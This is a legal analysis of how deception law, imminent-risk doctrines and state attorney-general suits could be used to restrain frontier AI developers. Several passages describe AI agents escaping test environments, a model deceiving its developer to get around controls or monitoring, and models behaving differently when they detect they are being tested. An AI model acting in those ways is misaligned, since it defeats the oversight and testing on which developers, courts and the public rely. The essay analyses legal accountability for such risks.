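The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue AI companies for deception without an AI-specific statute. Under its 1983 policy, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect which product they choose or how they use it. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that anyone was deceived.

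The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. An AI company that advertises that its monitors catch 99 percent of attempted escapes can therefore be liable for deception if it never tested the monitors, even if nobody can show the true figure. This requirement helps the FTC when only the developer has the evidence.

The FTC could have more trouble proving materiality. A sentence about escape tests on page 90 of a technical report may matter a lot to researchers but have no effect on a customer paying for homework help. The FTC would have a better case over a claim made to business customers, who give agents access to their networks and have an obvious interest in whether the developer can control those agents.

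Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency ask a federal court for an injunction when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. In FTC v. Shire ViroPharma (2019), a federal appeals court read those words literally. The FTC had accused a drug company of filing many baseless petitions and lawsuits to keep cheaper versions of its antibiotic off the market. The filings ended in 2012, and the FTC sued in 2017. The court upheld the dismissal of the suit because the FTC hadn't alleged that the company was breaking the law or about to, and it held that a likelihood of the company doing so again someday wasn't enough.

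A developer that has deleted a false claim would rely on this decision, which binds federal courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania but not in California, where several of the largest developers have their headquarters. The federal appeals court that covers California said in FTC v. Evans Products (1985) that past wrongs can justify an injunction if they are likely to recur. The difference between the two appeals courts hardly matters if the false claim is still online. The FTC can also bring an administrative case, in which it can order a company to stop a deceptive practice without first going to court.

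In AMG Capital Management v. FTC (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that section 13(b) of the FTC Act doesn't authorise orders to repay money. A lower court had used it to order a payday lender to pay $1.27 billion for misleading borrowers. Courts can still issue injunctions under it. Civil penalties are usually available only when a company breaks a specific rule or an earlier FTC order, so a first lie about AI safety would probably lead to an injunction or an administrative order.

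The FTC is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It opened the inquiry in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the inquiry concerns allegations of unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency sent both companies civil subpoenas two weeks after confirming the inquiry. The subpoenas cover marketing materials as well as safeguards and security incidents, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, which also cites a source who said that the FTC planned to seek testimony from top executives.

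The FTC's request for marketing materials suggests that it is comparing what the companies told customers with what happened internally, as it would to build a deception case. In mid-October the agency was still gathering documents by subpoena and declined to comment further, so it had not yet publicly found that either company deceived anyone.

### State deception law

The UCL's ban on fraudulent practices resembles the FTC's test, since a practice need only be likely to deceive the public. California's separate False Advertising Law prohibits advertising claims that a business knew, or with reasonable care should have known, were untrue or misleading. A court can enjoin anyone who "violates or proposes to violate" that law.

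Private plaintiffs have a better chance of suing over a false statement about a safety plan than over a failure to publish one. In Kwikset v. Superior Court (2011), customers had bought locks with a "Made in U.S.A." label that they said was false. The California Supreme Court held that a customer who wouldn't have bought a product without the false claim has lost money and can sue. A company that paid for an AI agent because the developer promised outside safety testing could make the same argument, but a member of the public who only fears a catastrophe could not.

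Developers make many of their safety claims in essays, interviews and technical reports, which they could argue are contributions to public debate rather than advertising. The California Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in Kasky v. Nike (2002). Nike had answered critics of its overseas factories with letters and press releases about working conditions there. By four votes to three, the court treated these statements as commercial speech because a business was making factual claims about its own operations to potential customers in order to sell its products. A developer's account of how it tests its models could meet that description, though its opinion about whether AI in general threatens humanity probably wouldn't.

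New York's attorney general can also pursue a single deceptive act under the state's FAIR Business Practices Act, according to the National Law Review. The Act is easier to use against one false safety claim than section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which requires repeated or persistent fraud or illegality.

### Statements to investors

Developers that sell shares to the public must file a registration statement, as Anthropic has done. Much of what a developer tells investors about safety is opinion, and the main precedent on such opinions is Omnicare v. Laborers District Council (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, said in its registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued the company, alleging illegal kickbacks, and investors claimed the statement had misled them.

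Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can still lead to liability in three ways:

- The speaker didn't actually hold the opinion.
- The sentence includes a false fact. "We believe our models are safe because an outside laboratory tests each one" is false if no laboratory does.
- The speaker leaves out facts about the basis for the opinion, and the omission makes it misleading. An investor who reads that a company believes its conduct is lawful would expect it to have made some inquiry, such as asking a lawyer.

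The omission rule is the most useful one against an AI developer. If a company tells investors that it believes its safeguards are adequate, and its own safety team has just reported that they aren't, the company may have misled investors even if its chief executive sincerely disagreed with the team. Kagan warned that one contrary view inside a company doesn't always make such a statement misleading, since investors know that companies weigh conflicting facts.

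A company can also mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. In 2023 the federal appeals court for California let shareholders proceed with a suit against Facebook, which had told investors that its users' data could be misused, although the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had already misused it. A developer whose agents have escaped from a test environment would risk a similar suit if it told investors only that agents might escape.

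Investors who sue over a false registration statement normally get damages. The Securities and Exchange Commission can seek an injunction against anyone who is breaking or is "about to" break the Securities Act. It can also issue a stop order, which suspends a registration statement that is false or misleading about a material fact. A company that can't sell its shares may have less money to train models, though the stop order doesn't forbid training.

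A court can issue any of these injunctions before a catastrophe, because the misleading statement is itself the violation. A judge can find that a developer lied about its monitoring without deciding whether an unmonitored model would have hurt anyone. The developer also has little to lose from an order to stop making a false claim, since it has no legitimate interest in making one.

### Six statements from an invented company

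Suppose Calder makes the following statements on its website.

| Statement | Kind | What would make it false or misleading | Could it support a case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safety is our priority." | Puffery | Nothing that a court could measure | Almost never on its own |
| "We believe our safeguards are adequate." | Opinion | Calder's leaders didn't believe it, or left out facts that undercut it | Yes, with internal documents |
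| "Our next model won't be able to break out of a test environment." | Forecast | Calder had no reasonable basis for it, or had results pointing the other way | Sometimes |
| "We will stop training if a model can help a novice make a pathogen." | Promise | Calder never meant to keep it | Yes, and more easily if the promise is in its safety plan |
| "An outside laboratory tested this model before release." | Checkable fact | The laboratory tested another version, or none | Yes |
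| "Every test run is monitored." | Checkable fact | Calder left some runs unmonitored, and the gap was material | Yes |

Puffery is a boast so vague that no reasonable person would rely on it. "Safety is our priority" is an example, because a company can always say that it cares about safety but has other priorities. The sentence might still help a plaintiff as part of a larger claim, such as when it appears above a list of tests that Calder never ran.

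A forecast isn't false just because events turn out differently. Federal law gives some companies extra protection from investors' suits over forecasts that carry meaningful warnings, but that protection doesn't cover initial public offerings. Calder's forecast would be easier to challenge if an earlier model had already broken out and Calder had changed nothing since.

The promise to stop training is the most useful of the six to someone who wants to restrain development. Under ordinary fraud law, a broken promise counts as a lie only if the speaker didn't intend to keep it, which is hard to prove. If the promise is in Calder's safety plan, breaking it violates SB 53 whatever Calder intended.

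The word "every" makes the claim about monitoring easy to disprove. Suppose Calder carried out 10,000 test runs in a year and left 40 unmonitored. The claim would be false, but Calder would argue that a gap of 0.4 percent isn't material. That argument would succeed if the 40 were routine checks of spelling and arithmetic, but not if they were the runs in which the model practised hacking, which a reader would most want Calder to watch. Calder and the state might also disagree about what "monitored" means. Most readers wouldn't call a run monitored if a program recorded it and sent alerts that nobody read.

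### From correcting a lie to restraining development

A court or agency can order a company to stop making a false claim and to correct it. For decades the maker of Listerine advertised that its mouthwash helped to prevent colds. In Warner-Lambert v. FTC (1977), a federal appeals court upheld an FTC order that required the company to include a correction in about $10 million of future advertising. A similar order could require Calder to tell its customers which test runs it had failed to monitor.

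Some FTC orders go further and change what a company does. The FTC accused Zoom, the video-call company, of falsely claiming that it protected calls with end-to-end encryption. Under a settlement announced in 2020, Zoom had to set up a security programme and have an outsider assess it every two years. An AI developer that lied about its monitoring might similarly have to build a monitoring system and let outsiders inspect it. But Zoom kept offering its service, and because it agreed to the order, the case is weak evidence of what a judge would impose on a company that resisted.

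If a court orders Calder only to stop claiming that it monitors every run, Calder can change the sentence to "We monitor most test runs" and keep testing as before. The public is better informed, but the unmonitored runs are just as dangerous. A company may also respond to a rule against lying by making fewer specific claims. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a low floor, since a developer need only adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it.

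A plaintiff who wants to restrain development therefore has to show more than a false statement, and the most direct option is to show that the developer broke its safety plan. If Calder's plan promises to monitor every test of a model with hacking skills, a judge with power to enforce the plan by injunction could forbid unmonitored tests. The judge could also enforce a promise to stop training. Calder could then change the plan, publish its reasons and ask the judge to lift the order, because SB 53 doesn't forbid a developer to weaken its own promises.

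A judge could enforce a binding state standard whatever a company had written in its safety plan. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that California published recommendations on 18 November for legislation with safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers, but these are only proposals so far.

The FTC Act's ban on unfair practices covers conduct as well as speech. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The FTC could use the ban against dangerous testing even if the developer had never said anything false. But the agency would have to show that injury was likely, which would require evidence about the model and its safeguards.

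A developer's lie can still help a plaintiff who has to prove danger, because outsiders can rarely see the developer's safeguards and a judge depends heavily on the developer's account of them. If a judge found that Calder lied about monitoring, the judge would have good reason to doubt its other assurances and to order an outside inspection before relying on them. The judge would have much less reason to halt training on that finding alone, because a company can lie about a harmless model.

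## Imminent risk

Even if a developer has lied about its safeguards, a judge must consider whether its systems are dangerous before ordering it to stop work. A plaintiff who claims imminent risk is alleging that danger. But "imminent" has two meanings, and a plaintiff can prove one much earlier than the other.

### A harm about to happen, or a danger that exists now

"Imminent" can describe the harm itself, as when an AI agent has broken into a dam's control system and will open the gates tonight. The word can also describe a dangerous condition that exists now, even if the harm comes years later or never. Suppose thieves copy the weights of a model that can help design a virus. They may wait two years before using it, but the danger begins with the theft. If a judge insists on imminent harm, the state can do nothing about the theft until an attack is close, and by then it may not be able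 to find the thieves.

Federal hazardous-waste law uses the second meaning. Under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), anyone can sue a company whose waste "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment to health or the environment". In 1988 KFC Western found petroleum in the soil during building work at its Los Angeles restaurant. It spent $211,000 on removing the soil and later sued the land's previous owners for the money. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Meghrig v. KFC Western, Inc.* (1996). Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the threat must exist when the plaintiff sues, "although the impact of the threat may not be felt until later", and KFC had removed the soil long before it sued. The section also provides only for injunctions, so KFC couldn't have used it to recover past costs even if the threat had remained.

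A plaintiff who relied only on an AI agent's past escape from a test environment would face the same problem as KFC if the developer had since repaired that environment. The plaintiff would have to show that some danger remains, perhaps because the company is testing stronger models with the same inadequate monitoring.

O'Connor didn't decide how likely the later harm must be. Judge Bruce Selya answered that question for the federal appeals court in Boston in *Maine People's Alliance and Natural Resources Defense Council v. Mallinckrodt, Inc* (2006). A chemical plant in Orrington, Maine, which Mallinckrodt owned from 1967 to 1982, put tons of waste containing mercury into the Penobscot River. Two environmental groups asked for a study of the river downstream. Their expert, the aquatic biologist Robert Livingston, thought it "highly likely" that the harm was real and severe, but admitted that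 he had not "done the right research to determine that". The trial judge found Mallinckrodt liable and ordered it to pay for the study. The laboratory work alone would probably cost about $4 million.

Mallinckrodt argued that the statute required a grave harm that was more likely than not to occur. Selya held that a "reasonable prospect" of serious future harm is enough if the threat is near-term. The harm itself could come later, he explained, giving the example of a carcinogen that a company releases today and that may cause cancer in 20 years. The trial judge had ruled out relief for risks that are remote in time, completely speculative or trivial.

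Plaintiffs in AI cases can't assume that this lenient test will apply. Selya relied heavily on the word "may", which had replaced "is presenting" when Congress amended a related provision in 1980. He also refused to assume that "imminent" means the same thing in every statute. Without a statute like RCRA, a plaintiff must meet the ordinary federal requirement to show that irreparable harm is likely. SB 1047 would have referred to an imminent "risk or threat", which sounds more like a present danger than an imminent harm, but the bill was vetoed, so no court had to interpret the phrase.

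Neither meaning easily covers a model that nobody has trained yet. Mercury in a river and stolen weights already exist, while a more capable successor to today's models is only planned. A plaintiff who wants to stop that model's training has to identify something dangerous that is already present, such as a test environment that agents can leave, and explain why training the next model would make it worse.

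### Emergency powers over products and workplaces

Congress has granted similar powers over consumer products and workplaces. Section 12 of the Consumer Product Safety Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15*, lets the Consumer Product Safety Commission go to federal court over an "imminently hazardous consumer product". Section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, reproduced in OSHA's *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers*, lets the Secretary of Labor do the same over imminent dangers in a workplace.

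| | Hazardous waste | Consumer products | Workplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Waste that may present an imminent and substantial endangerment | Imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness or severe injury | Danger that could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously harm someone immediately, or before ordinary enforcement can remove it |
| Plaintiff | Any person, usually after 90 days' notice | The Commission | The Secretary of Labor |
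| Possible order | Stop the conduct or take other necessary action, such as cleaning up | Seizure, recall, repair, replacement, refund or public warning | Correct the danger and keep people away from it |
| Duration | Not fixed by the section | Temporary or permanent | Five days at most for a restraining order without notice; an injunction can last until the enforcement proceeding ends |
| Source | O'Connor | U.S. Code | OSHA |

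The workplace statute has the most practical definition of imminence because it depends on whether harm could occur before ordinary enforcement could prevent it. If a trench could collapse this afternoon and an ordinary citation would take weeks, the danger is imminent. Applied to AI, the test would be whether a model could do serious damage before an ordinary lawsuit or regulatory proceeding could stop it. Since a trial may be years away and a training run takes months, many dangers would meet the timing requirement. The state would still have to show that it was reasonable to expect death or serious physical harm.

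If the Secretary arbitrarily fails to seek an order, the workplace statute also lets a worker who may be injured ask a court to compel the Secretary to seek one. The laws on frontier AI provide no such remedy against an attorney general who ignores a warning.

The government's suit over all-terrain vehicles shows that a hazard can be imminent when statistics predict more deaths, even if no one can tell who will die. The vehicles were already on sale and hundreds of people had died when the government sued the main manufacturers under section 12 in December 1987. The companies settled and agreed to stop selling three-wheeled models. AI plaintiffs have no similar record of past mass-casualty events, though they may have one of smaller events, such as intrusions into other companies' computers.

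Under all three statutes, a court can act on the danger itself. The environmental groups in Maine did not allege that Mallinckrodt had broken a federal discharge limit, and the Commission can sue whether or not a safety rule covers the product. The lack of a similar power is the main gap in AI law, where a plaintiff usually has to find some other violation first.

The existing statutes fit AI poorly. The waste statute wouldn't apply because model weights aren't waste. The consumer statute covers articles that people buy or use, and lawyers would dispute whether software is one, let alone a model still in a laboratory. The workplace statute protects people where they work, so if an agent shut down a distant hospital's computers, the statute wouldn't protect the patients.

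### What the frontier-AI statutes do with imminence

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer that learns of a critical safety incident to report it within 24 hours if it creates an "imminent risk" of death or serious injury. The report must go to an appropriate authority, such as a police force or another public safety agency. For other critical safety incidents, the developer has 15 days to report to the Office of Emergency Services.

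The duty begins only once there is a "critical safety incident", and SB 53 recognises four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

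The first three kinds of incident require that somebody has already been harmed. Only the fourth covers a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. If thieves steal the weights of a model that can help design a virus, the theft doesn't count as an incident unless someone has been injured. The developer therefore doesn't have to file a 24-hour report under this section while everyone is still healthy, which is an odd result for an emergency warning.

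A large developer that fails to report can owe up to $1 million. SB 53 does not empower the authority that receives the report to order anything. The police might open a criminal investigation, and the Attorney General could sue for public nuisance, but the developer may have sent its report to a different agency. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General can share incident reports with other public bodies. Reports to the Office are exempt from California's public-records law, so a private plaintiff can't get them simply by asking the agency.

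As of November 2026, none of the three state acts on frontier developers, in California, New York and Illinois, made imminent risk a ground for a court order. New York's amended act allows a penalty for failing to report an incident, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. The original New York act, which will never take effect, came closer by forbidding a large developer to deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also allowed injunctions, according to the trade publication PYMNTS, so a judge could have blocked a dangerous release without considering whether the harm was imminent.

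### How courts have handled disputed catastrophes

Since no court has ruled on an AI catastrophe, the nearest precedents come from mining, nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and particle physics.

In Reserve Mining v. EPA (1975), the feared harm was cancer. Reserve Mining processed iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and dumped about 67,000 tons of waste a day into Lake Superior. The waste contained fibres resembling asbestos, some of which reached Duluth's drinking water, and the plant also released fibres into the air. Doctors knew that workers who inhaled large amounts of asbestos developed cancer unusually often, but not whether people who swallowed the fibres or inhaled much smaller amounts faced the same danger. A study of tissue from dead Duluth residents found virtually no such fibres.

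In April 1974, Judge Miles Lord ordered the plant to stop its discharges immediately, which put about 3,000 jobs at risk. The appeals court suspended his order within two days. In its main ruling the following year, the court could not find that harm was more likely than not. It still ordered the company to stop discharging into the lake, because the water-pollution statute covered conduct "endangering" health and the evidence raised a reasonable medical concern. The judges gave the company time to build a disposal site on land because they did not consider the danger imminent.

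The judges thus needed only a weaker showing of danger to order the company to act, and used imminence to decide how fast it had to do so. An AI developer could face the same kind of order, such as one giving it six months to build a secure test environment. But Selya later pointed out that "endangering" had no qualifier in that statute, and that the judges of the time seem to have thought "imminent and substantial endangerment" harder to prove.

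The feared disaster was much larger in the 1971 case over Amchitka, an island in Alaska's Aleutian chain. The Atomic Energy Commission planned to explode a nuclear warhead of almost five megatons deep underground. Environmental groups claimed that the blast could set off an earthquake and a tsunami or leak radiation. Some scientists shared these fears, but the Commission's scientists considered the chances very small. In court, the groups argued that the Commission's environmental impact statement had left out responsible opposing views.

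The federal appeals court in Washington thought the groups had raised serious questions about the statement but refused to stop the test. The government said delay would harm national security and foreign policy, and the judges said they couldn't assess that claim. On the morning of 6 November the U.S. Supreme Court also refused, by four votes to three. Neither court decided which scientists were right. The Commission exploded the warhead hours later. The shock measured about magnitude 7, but no tsunami followed.

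In Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler (1985), the plaintiffs won a narrower order. University of California scientists wanted to spray potato plants with bacteria genetically altered to protect crops from frost. The activist Jeremy Rifkin and others claimed that the bacteria might spread and even affect rainfall, because the natural strain may help ice form in clouds. The National Institutes of Health had approved the trial after a review that barely considered whether the bacteria would leave the field. The appeals court upheld an injunction against the trial because the agency had not done an adequate environmental assessment, but threw out a wider ban on approving similar experiments. Scientists carried out field trials in 1987 after further review, and nobody reported lasting harm.

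In March 2008, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop work on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. The plaintiffs in the case, Sancho v. Department of Energy, feared that the accelerator's collisions would create a tiny black hole or an exotic form of matter that would consume the Earth. CERN's reviewers answered that cosmic rays had been producing collisions at least as energetic throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the stars.

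The judge dismissed the case in September 2008, after the first beams had circulated, without ruling on the physics. She found that the environmental statute applied only to major federal actions, and the United States had paid less than a tenth of the collider's cost and did not control it. The appeals court affirmed in 2010 because the plaintiff lacked standing. The plaintiff's fear was speculative, and an order against the American government wouldn't have stopped CERN.

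Plaintiffs won an order in the two cases where the danger was local and the court could order a limited remedy, and lost in the two where they feared an earthquake or the end of the world. That pattern comes from only four cases, and the courts decided the two losses on national security and the lack of American control rather than the size of the feared disaster. The precedents are also less useful against an AI company because three of the four rested on a statute that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their actions, and a private company training a model with its own money usually has no such duty.

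### Experts with a stake in the answer

In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson asked what a judge should have done if the collider suit had required a ruling on the physics. He pointed out that almost everyone able to assess the danger worked in particle physics and stood to benefit from the collider. A judge couldn't check the equations or easily find a neutral expert.

Johnson proposed that judges examine the people and institutions behind a scientific assurance. They can ask whether the theory is settled, whether the work may contain mistakes, whether the group tends to dismiss bad news, and whether money or careers depend on the answer. The history of the collider's safety case concerned him. Physicists first argued that colliders couldn't make black holes. When new theories suggested they might, physicists argued that the black holes would evaporate. When others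 questioned that, CERN's reviewers turned to evidence from dense stars. Each argument may have been sound, and scientists are supposed to improve their arguments, but a judge could reasonably ask how much confidence the earlier ones had deserved.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg put a similar point into a formula in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). The overall chance of a catastrophe has two parts:

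P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the safety argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a safety argument is used to estimate the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the original estimate, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. A judge can learn something about that chance without understanding the science, for instance by asking how often the same group's earlier assurances have failed.

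Johnson's questions are useful against an AI developer that answers every concern with a report by its own staff. If the company assured people that its test environment was isolated and an agent then got out, a judge has a reason to discount the next assurance. But a plaintiff can't prove that harm is likely just by discrediting the defence, because an expert with a conflict of interest may still be right.

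The AI cases also differ from the collider case in that several heads of AI companies have warned about their own products, while few particle physicists thought the collider was dangerous. People are usually easier to believe when they speak against their own financial interest, but it isn't entirely clear that these executives are doing so. A warning can make a product sound powerful to investors, and it can support regulation that smaller rivals would struggle to afford.

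### A break-even calculation

An economist might decide these cases by comparing expected costs. As an illustration, suppose an order would delay a model at a cost of $10 billion, and the feared catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The order pays for itself when

reduction in probability × $1 trillion > $10 billion

which means that it has to lower the probability of catastrophe by more than 1 percentage point.

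The benefit of an order depends on how much it reduces the risk, which can be much less than the risk itself. Suppose an expert puts the risk at 4 percent, and a security check during the delay would lower it to 1.5 percent. The order prevents $25 billion in expected damage and costs $10 billion, for a net benefit of $15 billion. If the developer instead waits six months and then trains the same model in the same way, the order costs the public $10 billion and prevents almost no damage. If a rival trains an equally dangerous model in the meantime, the reduction might be only half a percentage point, worth $5 billion, and the order costs more than it saves even though the 4 percent estimate was correct.

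Courts have come close to this arithmetic. In American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products (1986), Judge Richard Posner wrote that a judge should grant a preliminary injunction if

P × (harm to the plaintiff from a refusal) > (1 − P) × (harm to the defendant from an order)

But P in this formula is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial. It measures how strong the legal claim is and does not directly measure how likely a catastrophe is. Other judges criticised the formula as falsely precise, and most courts use the traditional tests instead.

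They have good reasons to be reluctant. Courts punish or restrain people for breaking the law, and an action with a bad expected value doesn't in itself break any law. The estimates may also be close to guesses. If the break-even reduction is 1 point, and one expert estimates 3 points and the other 0.1, the result depends entirely on which expert the judge believes.

Very large losses cause a further problem, because even a tiny reduction in risk can then seem to justify an expensive order. If a plaintiff values human extinction at $10 quadrillion, an order costing $10 billion would pay for itself by lowering the risk by one in a million. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so a plaintiff could stop almost any new technology by describing a terrible enough disaster. A developer could likewise oppose an order by claiming that the delayed model had a small chance of curing cancer.

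The case for the calculation is that judges already compare harms, and writing out the comparison would show their assumptions. At the first step, an ordinary likelihood test treats a 2 percent chance of a broken window the same as a 2 percent chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, which is hard to defend to the people who would suffer the disaster. The developer's $10 billion figure is also a forecast, and a judge who refuses an order because the numbers are uncertain is still choosing between the two risks without explaining how.

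Existing law lets a judge consider the costs of an order without requiring proof that its benefits exceed them. Selya agreed that a judge should consider the balance of harms before ordering a remedy, but he upheld the mercury study without such proof because Congress wanted courts to deal with dangerous waste. He added that an order could go too far if its cost was much greater than any benefit, and he gave weight to Mallinckrodt's failure to propose something cheaper. Similarly, the consumer-product statute does not require the Commission to compare costs and benefits before it sues.

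A judge in an AI case could use the break-even point in the same limited way, after the plaintiff has proved a violation. It would help the judge avoid an order that costs billions and barely lowers the risk, but it is a poor reason on its own to grant an order, since no legislature has asked courts to set the acceptable level of AI risk. Mallinckrodt argued that judges lack the expertise to make such decisions about pollution. Selya answered that judges weigh technical evidence all the time, in patent cases for example, and that Congress had given them this task. Without a similar statute, a judge in an AI case could rely only on the argument that courts regularly weigh technical evidence.

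### What could show imminence for an AI system

A plaintiff can draw on past incidents, test results and what developers themselves have said about the odds.

Past incidents show that a kind of failure can happen in practice, and a series of them can show how often. Suppose a company loses control of its agents 80 times in a year, at a steady rate. The chance that it gets through the next month without another loss of control is about one in 800. Another loss of control is therefore imminent in any sense of the word, but 80 harmless incidents don't show how bad the worst one would be. To show that a catastrophe is imminent, the plaintiff needs evidence that the damage grows with the model's abilities, or that luck prevented serious harm in an earlier case.

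A defendant would cite Los Angeles v. Lyons (1983). Police officers had choked Lyons during a traffic stop, and he asked for an injunction against chokeholds. The U.S. Supreme Court refused because he couldn't show that officers were likely to choke him again. When an AI developer runs similar agents thousands of times a day, their behavior is easier to predict than one man's next encounter with the police. But a private plaintiff would still have to show a realistic threat to itself, while a state suing on the public's behalf wouldn't have to identify a particular victim.

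Test results can come closer to showing a specific danger. The most persuasive would be a result that crosses a threshold in the developer's own safety plan, because the developer could hardly call its own measure meaningless. Suppose that, under the plan, a model counts as dangerous if it can break into a well-defended network without human help, and the model does so in 6 of 20 tests. The plaintiff would then have to show that the model could break into real networks, whether through a release, a theft or a poorly isolated test. The developer would probably answer that the tested model lacked its normal safeguards, but that answer is weaker when the danger comes from testing itself.

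Good test results are weaker evidence of safety than they look, since a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and testers can miss an ability that users later find. This weakens the developer's defence but does not prove the plaintiff's case. The best evidence may come from employees. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they tell the Attorney General about company activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. A safety engineer who can explain which test failed and identify who decided to continue anyway would help a judge more than another outside forecast.

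Executives' estimates of the risk get the most attention. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September 2025 that he saw a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI. A plaintiff suing a company can generally use its chief executive's statements against it despite the hearsay rule. Anthropic would therefore find it awkward to argue that the risk is imaginary.

Such a number still has to be converted into the risk that a court order could reduce. Suppose an executive means a 25 percent chance spread evenly over 20 years, and five companies are equally likely to cause the disaster. The chance that one particular company causes it in the 18 months before a trial is then less than 0.4 percent. Even eliminating this risk would be a reduction smaller than the 1-point break-even above. If the executive thinks most of the danger falls in the next three years, the figure rises to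 about 2.5 percent. The headline number doesn't specify the event, when it might happen or whose model would cause it, so the plaintiff's lawyer should ask the executive about all three.

A developer's decision to pause training can also be evidence of danger, since a company rarely gives up revenue over a danger it doesn't believe is real. Federal evidence rules generally stop a plaintiff from using later safety measures to prove that a company was at fault, so that companies aren't punished for fixing things. The rules allow other uses, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes that. But a pause also weakens the plaintiff's case, because it reduces the danger that the plaintiff has to prove.

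### Whether a general warning proves a specific danger

In May 2023 the leaders of several AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A developer's lawyer could argue that this general warning doesn't prove an imminent risk from any particular system, because it doesn't specify a model, a date or how the harm would happen.

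That objection is mostly right. The trial judge in the Mallinckrodt case accepted that mercury is highly poisonous but held that contaminated mud alone was not enough, so he looked at how the mercury could reach its victims. Mercury levels in the lower Penobscot's sediment were five times those in a comparable river. Microbes were turning the mercury into methylmercury, a more dangerous form, which was building up through the food web in animals from minnows and lobsters to eagles. People who lived nearby had stopped eating the river's fish. These findings connected the general science, which explained why they mattered, to one river and one company.

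A plaintiff suing an AI developer would similarly need to show that a specific model has a dangerous ability, that there is a route by which it could harm people, and that the safeguards along that route are failing. General warnings can't establish these facts, but they can support the claim that such a failure would be serious, and they make it hard for a developer to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

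But a judge shouldn't require too much detail either. Nobody can describe in advance exactly how a new kind of system will fail, so requiring the precise mechanism would rule out every case until after the accident. Livingston couldn't describe the precise harm to the Penobscot, but Selya compared Livingston's evidence to a great deal of smoke, which justified looking for a fire. The order matched that evidence by making Mallinckrodt pay for a study and leaving any clean-up for later. Someone suing an AI developer could use the same reasoning to ask for outside testing if they had evidence of repeated escapes but no proof of an approaching disaster.

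A developer may also be responsible for the lack of specific evidence. Regulators had told Mallinckrodt to study the mercury downstream, and the trial judge found that the company had deliberately made only minimal efforts to do so. Similarly, an AI company that declines to test whether its model can escape shouldn't be able to defeat a lawsuit by pointing out that nobody knows whether the model can.

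Even an order to investigate an AI model can come too late. The environmental groups sued Mallinckrodt on 10 April 2000 and tried their case in March 2002, according to the federal court for the District of Maine (2015). The judge approved the study plan in August 2005. An AI developer could replace the model in question several times before receiving a similar order.

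## The suits by state attorneys general

Ten states sued OpenAI between June and November 2026, and all rely mainly on consumer-protection law and public nuisance. Florida and eight other states mostly allege harm to people who used ChatGPT, but they also want limits on models that OpenAI has yet to build. California's case concerns what OpenAI's agents did, during testing, to companies and public bodies that weren't using them.

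### Florida's complaint and the detour to federal court

Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI companies and Altman on 1 June in a state court in Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten counts, four of them under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. In those four, he alleges that OpenAI's practices are unfair, unconscionable and deceptive, and that the company collects data from children under 13 without the notice and parental consent that a federal privacy law requires. The other six counts are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

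The state alleges that ChatGPT encouraged suicides, gave advice on murder and left teenagers addicted. It blames both the chatbot's design and OpenAI's haste. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reports the allegation that OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's safety evaluation into a week to beat a Google launch. In the design count, the state argues that the danger of human extinction, which OpenAI itself describes, outweighs ChatGPT's benefits. It then turns to dangers it considers more immediate, such as advice about self-harm.

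In June, Florida requested orders that fit those allegations. They would require OpenAI to end the unfair and deceptive practices, get parents' consent before collecting young children's data, and stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks. The state also seeks damages, penalties of up to $10,000 per wilful violation, and a finding that distributing ChatGPT in Florida is a public nuisance. It did not specifically ask the court to bar new models, but it made the usual closing request for any other relief the court considers appropriate.

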